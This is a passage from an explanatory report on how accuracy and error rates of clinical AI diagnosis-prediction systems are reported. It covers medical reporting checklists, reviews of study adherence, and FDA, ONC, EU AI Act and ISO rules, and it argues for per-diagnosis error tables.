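| Subgroups | Fairness assessment, if the authors did one (23) | Results with intervals for key subgroups (23a) | Fairness, in the discussion (19a) |
| Error analysis | If the authors did one (23) | No item | Types of error, but not for classification (7a) |
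| Counts | Cross-tabulation against the reference standard (30) | Patients with and without the outcome (20a) | Documents or patients with and without the label (16a) |

The most useful item is STARD-AI's cross-tabulation, which gives the four counts used to calculate every error rate for one diagnosis. Neither TRIPOD checklist includes it. They cover only the number of patients with and without the disease, so a report could state that ten patients had a clot without stating how many of those ten the system found.

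STARD-AI also covers indeterminate results (item 19), which matters for language models that sometimes give no usable answer. Item 17b covers whether the people who set the reference labels could see the system's output, which may have been a problem in the Taiwanese coding study.

The class-imbalance item in TRIPOD+AI requires authors to say whether they recalibrated a model after balancing its training data. When a disease is rare, developers often show the model extra examples of it, so that it learns from equal numbers of patients with and without the disease. This inflates the predicted probabilities. If 1% of patients have a clot, training on equal numbers multiplies the odds by 99, and a patient whose true risk is 1% gets a prediction of about 50%. Doctors who order a scan when the predicted risk reaches 10% would then scan nearly everybody. Recalibration can correct the probabilities.

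#### Three gaps in the wording

TRIPOD+AI's item on thresholds applies only to studies that develop a model. If a hospital tests somebody else's model at its own threshold, no item plainly covers how it chose that threshold. This seems like an oversight, given that Michigan and Emory needed such different thresholds for the second Epic model.

In TRIPOD-LLM, the item on results (item 17) refers to item 7a for the metrics. But item 7a covers tasks such as summarizing, translating and answering questions at length, not classification, which includes assigning codes to notes. Researchers evaluating an existing model for coding must still define their metrics under item 7c, but the main checklist doesn't specify what those metrics should show. It also has no item on confidence intervals, although one item on limitations mentions statistical uncertainty.

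The third gap is in error analysis. STARD-AI asks authors to report one only "if undertaken", so those who did not analyse their system's errors have nothing to report. CONSORT-AI is stricter, and its item 19, which falls under harms, requires authors to describe any analysis of performance errors or justify not having done one. The CONSORT-AI paper explains that AI errors can be hard to foresee and could be catastrophic at scale, so readers need to know for which patients the system is safe. Investigators still choose what counts as an error. In a trial of a pulmonary embolism alarm, the obvious choice would be a missed clot, but a trial team could choose an error that reflects less badly on the system, such as a failure to produce any output.

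### No checklist requires results for each diagnosis

None of the three main checklists requires a false-negative rate or, for multi-label tasks, results for each class, and none mentions F1. A paper can follow any of them without reporting how often the system misses a particular disease.

This is probably because STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI assume one disease at a time. STARD-AI refers throughout to "the target condition", and TRIPOD+AI to "the outcome". If researchers treat each diagnosis as a separate target condition, item 30 of STARD-AI calls for one cross-tabulation per diagnosis, which is the per-class table that critics of averages want. That is the most sensible reading, but researchers working with 1,157 codes could easily read the item differently.

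For example, authors could pool all the decisions. System A's pooled counts are 674 true positives, 126 false negatives, 118 false positives and 3,082 true negatives. A paper could report these four counts, give a recall of 84% and a specificity of 96% with confidence intervals, and tick items 30 and 31 without telling readers that the system misses nine of ten pulmonary embolisms.

### Two ways to report System A

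A minimal results section for System A might read as follows:

> System A predicted patients' diagnoses with 93.9% accuracy.

A version that follows the spirit of the guidelines would be longer. The counts and intervals in this one come from the running example, and the other details are invented.

> The test set had 1,000 notes, one per patient. Two physicians labelled each patient from the full chart without seeing the system's output. System A flagged a diagnosis when its predicted probability was at least 0.50, a threshold the developers fixed before the test. They did not correct for class imbalance. Ten patients had a pulmonary embolism. The system found one and missed nine, a false-negative rate of 90.0% (95% CI 55.5–99.7). It also flagged one of the 990 patients without an embolism, a false-positive rate of 0.1% (0.0–0.6). It missed all four embolisms in men and five of six in women,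 too few cases to compare the sexes. In seven of the nine missed cases, the embolism appeared in the note only in a pasted radiology report. The false-negative rate was 10.0% (7.5–13.0) for hypertension, 20.0% (14.7–26.2) for diabetes and 30.0% (20.8–40.6) for heart failure. The supplement gives all counts for each diagnosis, and results by sex and age.

The second version covers the threshold, the reference labels, class imbalance, the intervals, the subgroups and the error analysis in under 200 words. Some of this would normally go in the methods section, along with the reasons for the threshold and the choice of measures. The detail is worth the space because a hospital can see from it that the system is nearly useless for finding clots.

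The first version falls short of STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI because it has no confidence interval. Adding one would only make an uninformative figure look more reliable. The interval would extend 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points either side of 93.9%, depending on how the errors cluster within notes. The sentence could satisfy item 17 of TRIPOD-LLM as it stands, provided the authors had named accuracy as their metric in advance.

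### How many studies follow the guidelines

Researchers in several areas of medicine have compared published studies with these checklists and consistently found that the studies often leave out important results. Few of these reviews concern clinical notes.

Many prediction studies do not report calibration. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) covers 75 studies of patients with sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 64 (85%) had an extractable AUROC or equivalent, but only 38 (51%) reported calibration and 37 (49%) assessed clinical utility, for example with a decision curve. The proportions are lower in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* (2026), which covers 28 studies of age-related muscle loss. Ten reported calibration and six had decision curves. None of the 28 met every TRIPOD+AI item that applied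 to it, and the best met 42 of 50.

Authors also tend to leave out confidence intervals. Cabitza and Jurman complain that studies usually give performance as a single number, often to two or three decimal places. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026) describes a check of abstracts about AI in joint replacement. Nearly all named a performance measure, but fewer than one in five gave a result with a confidence interval, and that share didn't rise between the two 18-month periods compared. Abstracts are short, so some of these papers may have given intervals in the main text. But many busy readers read only the abstract, and TRIPOD+AI's separate checklist for abstracts includes intervals.

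Reporting on class imbalance and errors is also poor. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025), a review of studies of cancer patients, found that 7 of 28 studies reported on class imbalance. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (2025) examined published results and protocols from 35 trials and found that they consistently lacked information on how researchers identified and analyzed performance errors, although CONSORT-AI has an item on this.

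Authors sometimes leave parts of the checklist blank. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for one study of acoustic signals has page references for most items but none for sample size or error analysis. An editor could spot those blanks in a minute, which is a decent argument for making authors submit the form.

#### Studies of language models

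*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 246 radiology studies of language models, published between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024, against TRIPOD-LLM and a similar checklist. All of them named the model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version and 41.1% gave the full prompts. Only 22.8% stated how many times the researchers asked the model each question, which matters because the same prompt can produce a different diagnosis when repeated. Of the 82 studies that compared three or more readers (models or people), 15 adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

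Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after July 25, 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. The share of studies that included full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, and no item improved by a statistically significant amount after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The later studies all came out within about five months of the guideline, so many authors had probably finished their work before they could have read it, and the comparison doesn't show that the guideline failed. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney care and found similar omissions in prompts and data descriptions. Few of those studies addressed fairness.

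*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues) reviewed 247 evaluations and found that 143 (57.9%) measured accuracy and 93 (37.7%) looked at fairness or inclusiveness. Its average "accuracy" of 0.73 should be read with caution, because it combines studies by treating accuracy, the area under the curve and F1 as equivalent indicators of correctness. On pulmonary embolism, System B has an accuracy of 0.96, an area under the curve of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.31, so an average across studies depends heavily on which measure each study reported.

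#### Why adherence scores are hard to compare

Some reviews also give an overall score, the percentage of items that a typical study reported. The average was 60% in the review of sexual health in cancer patients, but 34% in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026), which covers 53 studies.

The COVID-19 review concludes that machine-learning studies, at 28%, report less completely than studies with conventional statistical models, at 38%. The comparison is unfair because the review scored the conventional studies against the original TRIPOD checklist and the machine-learning studies against TRIPOD+AI, which has more items, including ones on fairness and patient involvement. TRIPOD+AI also came out in 2024, after most of the rush to build COVID-19 models, so many of the studies couldn't have followed it. Machine-learning studies may well report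 less completely, but these figures don't establish that.

de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, have since produced a standard scoring tool for TRIPOD+AI, with 136 elements and rules for scoring them. It should make later reviews easier to compare. A high score still won't mean that a study reported which diseases its system misses, since no item requires that.

### The complaint that there are too many guidelines

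*AI in Healthcare*, a post by the team that reviewed 26 guidelines for medical AI, reports that no universal, high-quality standard exists. Twelve of the 26 are specific to one medical field. Some of the guidelines came from a formal process with many kinds of participants, while others were written by a few experts without clearly involving anyone else. The team suspects this fragmentation is one reason so few studies fully comply.

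The number of reporting guidelines keeps growing. Suh and colleagues report that MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist for studies of the accuracy of language models in health care, appeared within two months of the first online version of TRIPOD-LLM. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* followed in February 2026. Someone who tests a language model on clinical notes today could reasonably choose MI-CLEAR-LLM, TRIPOD-LLM, REFINE or STARD-AI. Matsuoka and colleagues gave up on organizing their review around the health guidelines, partly because each one covers only certain kinds of study, and used a Japanese government framework for businesses instead.

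Guideline developers reply that different studies need different information. A trial report has to explain how researchers assigned patients to groups, which doesn't apply to a test on old notes. Gallifant and colleagues try to limit the burden with a modular checklist. Of its 50 subitems, 32 apply to every study and the rest depend on the design and the task, and a website shows authors only the ones they need. Collins and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI covers both conventional statistics and machine learning and replaces the 2015 version, which leaves fewer guidelines to sort through.

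As a compromise, the review of 26 guidelines identifies the items that at least half of them share, or at least half of those with a systematic development process, and suggests using these items as a baseline where no good specialized guideline exists. It also favors "living" guidelines, which the developers update as the technology changes. TRIPOD-LLM is one of these, with an expert panel that is supposed to meet every three months. Two studies may therefore both claim to follow TRIPOD-LLM but mean different versions, so Gallifant and colleagues tell authors to cite the version they used.

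Cabitza and Jurman argue that leading journals should go beyond better checklists and refuse papers that lack validation on large outside datasets, tests across different settings, and proper reporting of calibration and uncertainty. This would keep out more weak studies than a disclosure rule would, but it would also exclude useful early work by teams with access to only one hospital's notes.

For multi-label prediction, the overlap between guidelines seems less serious than their shared failure to ask for results for each diagnosis. The common baseline includes performance metrics, but merging all 26 guidelines into one would still allow a paper to report only an average. One extra item would fix this by requiring the threshold and the four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) for every diagnosis, with the dangerous diagnoses named in advance and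 their results shown in the main text.

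## What regulators and technical standards ask for

Journal checklists apply only to people who want to publish a paper. A company can sell a diagnosis-prediction system without publishing anything, and what it must then disclose depends mostly on whether the system counts as a medical device.

### When a system counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress excluded software for a hospital's administrative work, including claims and billing, from the definition of a device. A system that only suggests billing codes for completed hospital stays therefore needs no FDA review, regardless of how many diagnoses it misses.

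The 2016 law also exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency last revised on January 29, sets out four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
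- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

Systems that read notes can meet the first two conditions, since the FDA counts discharge summaries and written scan reports as medical information. The other two are harder. Software that offers a doctor a list of possible diagnoses can qualify as a non-device. Software that offers only one doesn't, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules against it if only one answer is clinically appropriate and it meets the other conditions. An alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis or stroke is always a device, partly because the doctor has too little time to check the reasoning. System B would be a device if it were used as a pulmonary embolism alarm, but not if a hospital used the same predictions only for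 billing.

The fourth condition gives developers a reason to disclose how well their software works. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the validation results, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies a lot. In one FDA example, the developer of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram discloses that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but not how those cases were distributed or which variables influenced each recommendation. The FDA treats that tool as a device. A classifier that gives a doctor only a code and a probability would probably count as a device for the same reason.

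The 2022 version of this guidance drew complaints that the FDA had added conditions that weren't in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA also withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices on January 7, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). However, the January 29 document still lists the international version of that guidance among the policies the agency intends to follow.

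The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Its Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, and generally excludes billing software. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before it is sold.

| Use of the system | United States | European Union |
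|---|---|---|
| Suggesting billing codes | Not a device | Normally not a device |
| Listing possible diagnoses for a doctor to review | Not a device if it meets all four conditions | Device |
| Sounding an alarm for sepsis or pulmonary embolism | Device | Device |
| Giving diagnoses directly to patients | Device | Device |

### The FDA's advice on reporting error rates

The FDA's most specific advice on error rates is its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which is final but not binding. It covers tests that give a positive or negative result for a single condition. Developers of multi-label systems can apply the advice to each diagnosis separately.

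The FDA recommends reporting the table of four counts, along with both sensitivity and specificity, each as a fraction and a percentage with a two-sided 95% confidence interval. For System A and pulmonary embolism, that would be a sensitivity of 1/10, or 10.0% (0.3–44.5), and a specificity of 989/990, or 99.9% (99.4–100.0). The agency also asks for results by clinical site and by relevant groups of patients.

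It discourages relying on overall agreement, which is calculated the same way as accuracy for one diagnosis. In its example, two new tests each agree with an older test on 552 of 572 people, or 96.5%. The first new test is positive for only 40 of the 59 people who tested positive on the older test, while the second is positive for 40 of 41.

#### When the reference is only another imperfect test

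The FDA reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. For any other comparison, developers should write "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". The arithmetic is the same, but the different names make it clear that the comparison method could be wrong.

Under this rule, most recall figures in research on ICD coding are misnamed if readers take them as evidence about disease, because a billing code is not the best available way to establish that a patient has a pulmonary embolism. "Agreement with hospital codes" would be a more accurate name.

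Agreement also depends on how common the disease is. In an FDA example, the positive agreement between two tests falls from 90.9% to 76.8% when the study includes four times as many healthy people, although neither test has changed.

The FDA also warns against "discrepant resolution", which means correcting the results by rechecking only the cases where the two methods disagree. Cases that both methods miss are never rechecked, so those errors stay hidden, as in the example of System D. In the FDA's example, the recheck makes the new test's false-negative rate appear to be 2.2% when it is actually 13.7%. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement.

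The FDA's advice on unclear results is also useful for language models, which sometimes give no usable answer. The agency warns that leaving these results out will probably bias the estimates. It suggests, as one option, calculating performance twice, counting every unclear result first as positive and then as negative.

### Newer FDA documents on AI

The FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in draft in January 2025. It covers what developers should submit before selling an AI device and how they should manage the device afterwards. Its appendices include an example model card (a short standard summary of a model) and an example public device summary that contains a model card.

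The document is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI that year.

In August, the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. In the paper, the FDA proposes judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach but asks for refinements.

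The second of those factors is hard to apply to multi-label prediction because the harm of an error varies by diagnosis. Giving the whole product one risk level would hide this variation.

### The federal rule on predictive tools and its repeal

Another American rule covers predictive tools whether or not they are medical devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification program for health-record software. According to the National Law Review, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, so the program's conditions affect most of the market.

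Since January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 has required certified software that includes a predictive tool to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these include who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers must describe the training and test data and name the uses the tool is unsuitable for. Users must be able to access all this in plain language from within the software.

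The ONC's HTI-1 rule defines a predictive tool broadly, as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" to support decisions (quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A developer that built a tool for predicting diagnoses from clinical notes into certified software would have to disclose the tool's performance, even if the FDA didn't regulate it. But the rule lets the developer choose the measure, so reporting a single average could be enough to comply.

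The government is repealing this requirement. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing what it calls the "model card" requirements, and it finalized the change on October 26, 2026, in the HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication, which ONC scheduled for October 28. Its main effective date is therefore December 27, and some parts follow on January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, the disclosure duty is still formally in force, but only for a few more weeks. HTI-5 also ends the duty to apply risk management to these tools.

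ONC went ahead with removing the model cards but retreated on much of the rest of its plan. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC removed 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, after proposing to remove 34. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the expected savings at $1.55 billion, but that figure is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

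After the repeal, the main federal pressure on developers of non-device tools to describe their validation results will come from the FDA's advice on letting doctors review the basis for a recommendation. That advice isn't binding and doesn't cover billing software.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the European Union, AI medical devices must comply with both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) describes the two as complementary. The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evaluation before sale and continued monitoring afterwards, and the AI Act adds duties such as data governance, record keeping and human oversight.

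The AI Act's accuracy requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that need an independent assessment. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state in the instructions for use that level and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

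Neither article specifies a measure or a minimum score. "Accuracy" here also covers more than the share of correct decisions, so a provider could choose recall, F1 or another measure. The provider of System A could conceivably declare only the system's per-decision accuracy and omit its miss rate for pulmonary embolism. An assessor could object only on the grounds that the measure was inappropriate, because the Act doesn't explicitly require results for each diagnosis.

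Providers also have more time than the original law gave them. An amendment in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to two later dates:

- **December 2, 2027**, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, which include emergency patient triage.
- **August 2, 2028**, for AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, which include most medical devices that predict diagnoses.

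Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence*, note criticism that the Act's definition of "high-risk" is unclear in health care, where the risk depends on the tool, its use and how closely people supervise it. For example, the billing version of a note-reading system would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, while the alarm version would fall within them.

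### ISO/IEC TS 4213

A technical standard could settle which measures to report. The most relevant is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 specification from the two main international standards bodies on how to assess machine-learning classifiers. It is voluntary, covers all industries and defines the common measures. It also describes how to compare classifiers fairly (for example, by keeping test data out of training) and lists statistical tests for checking whether one classifier's advantage over another could be due to chance.

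For tasks with two possible answers, the specification includes the confusion matrix (the counts of true and false positives and negatives), precision, recall and F1. For tasks where each case has exactly one of several labels, it describes micro, macro and weighted averages. For multi-label tasks, where a case can have more than one label, it describes Hamming loss, exact match and the Jaccard (overlap) index.

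This division works poorly for clinical notes. The three multi-label measures summarize whole notes or pool every decision, so none of them shows which diagnoses a system misses. System A scores better than System B on Hamming loss, for example. A developer would do better to treat each diagnosis as a separate two-answer task and use the measures for such tasks. The specification does not prevent this, but it gives a developer looking for the easiest way to comply no reason to do it.

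### What the public can see

The FDA publishes a summary of most devices it allows onto the market, but these summaries often leave out basic results. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 kinds of information. The average score was 3.3, and more than half of the summaries included no performance measure.

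*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found similar gaps across 692 devices. Detailed results of performance studies were available for 46.1% of them, and the race or ethnicity of the people tested was reported for only 3.6%.

FDA reviewers see far more than the public does, so a thin public summary doesn't mean the company did little testing. Most of these devices also analyze images rather than notes. Still, a hospital often can't use public documents to compare two products before buying one. Buyers in Europe get even less for many devices, because European law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class.

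### Whether the law should require results for each diagnosis

The California Attorney General (2026) opposed the repeal of the model cards in a February letter that compares them to nutrition labels. The comparison supports going further than the cards did. A nutrition label lists salt, sugar and fat separately because a person with high blood pressure needs to know about the salt, and an overall health score would be much less useful to them. Similarly, a hospital buying a clot alarm needs to know the error rates for clots, not just an overall score.

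Publishing the counts themselves takes little extra work. To calculate micro, macro or weighted F1, a developer must already count the true positives, false positives and false negatives for each diagnosis, or at least their totals across all diagnoses, and the software that does this can print the full table.

The objections are stronger if a law requires developers to prove good performance on each diagnosis. For very rare diseases, developers could need hundreds of thousands of notes to find enough test cases. They might respond by removing rare diseases from the list of diagnoses their systems predict, which would leave patients with those diseases worse off. The Chamber of Commerce warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, and this requirement could plausibly be one of those rules.

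Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC objected to the model cards for a different reason, a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The concern is fair, since a label helps only if someone reads it. But developers had been providing the cards for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop them, which left very little time to demonstrate utility. The most likely readers were also the people who choose software for a hospital, who have more time and more reason than a busy doctor to study a table of error rates.

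A published table could also mislead those buyers, because error rates change between hospitals, as they did for Epic's sepsis models. This is a good reason to publish the threshold and describe the test patients alongside the counts. Publishing an average instead wouldn't avoid the problem, because averages also change between hospitals and make it harder to see why.

Hospitals can ask for the table even if no law requires it. Wells and colleagues describe a large American health system whose review process requires the leader responsible for a proposed AI tool to submit its worst-case scenarios, along with published and unpublished information on its performance. A system of that size can probably refuse to buy from a vendor that won't supply error rates for dangerous diagnoses. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to run its own tests, so it would gain the most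 from a legal requirement.
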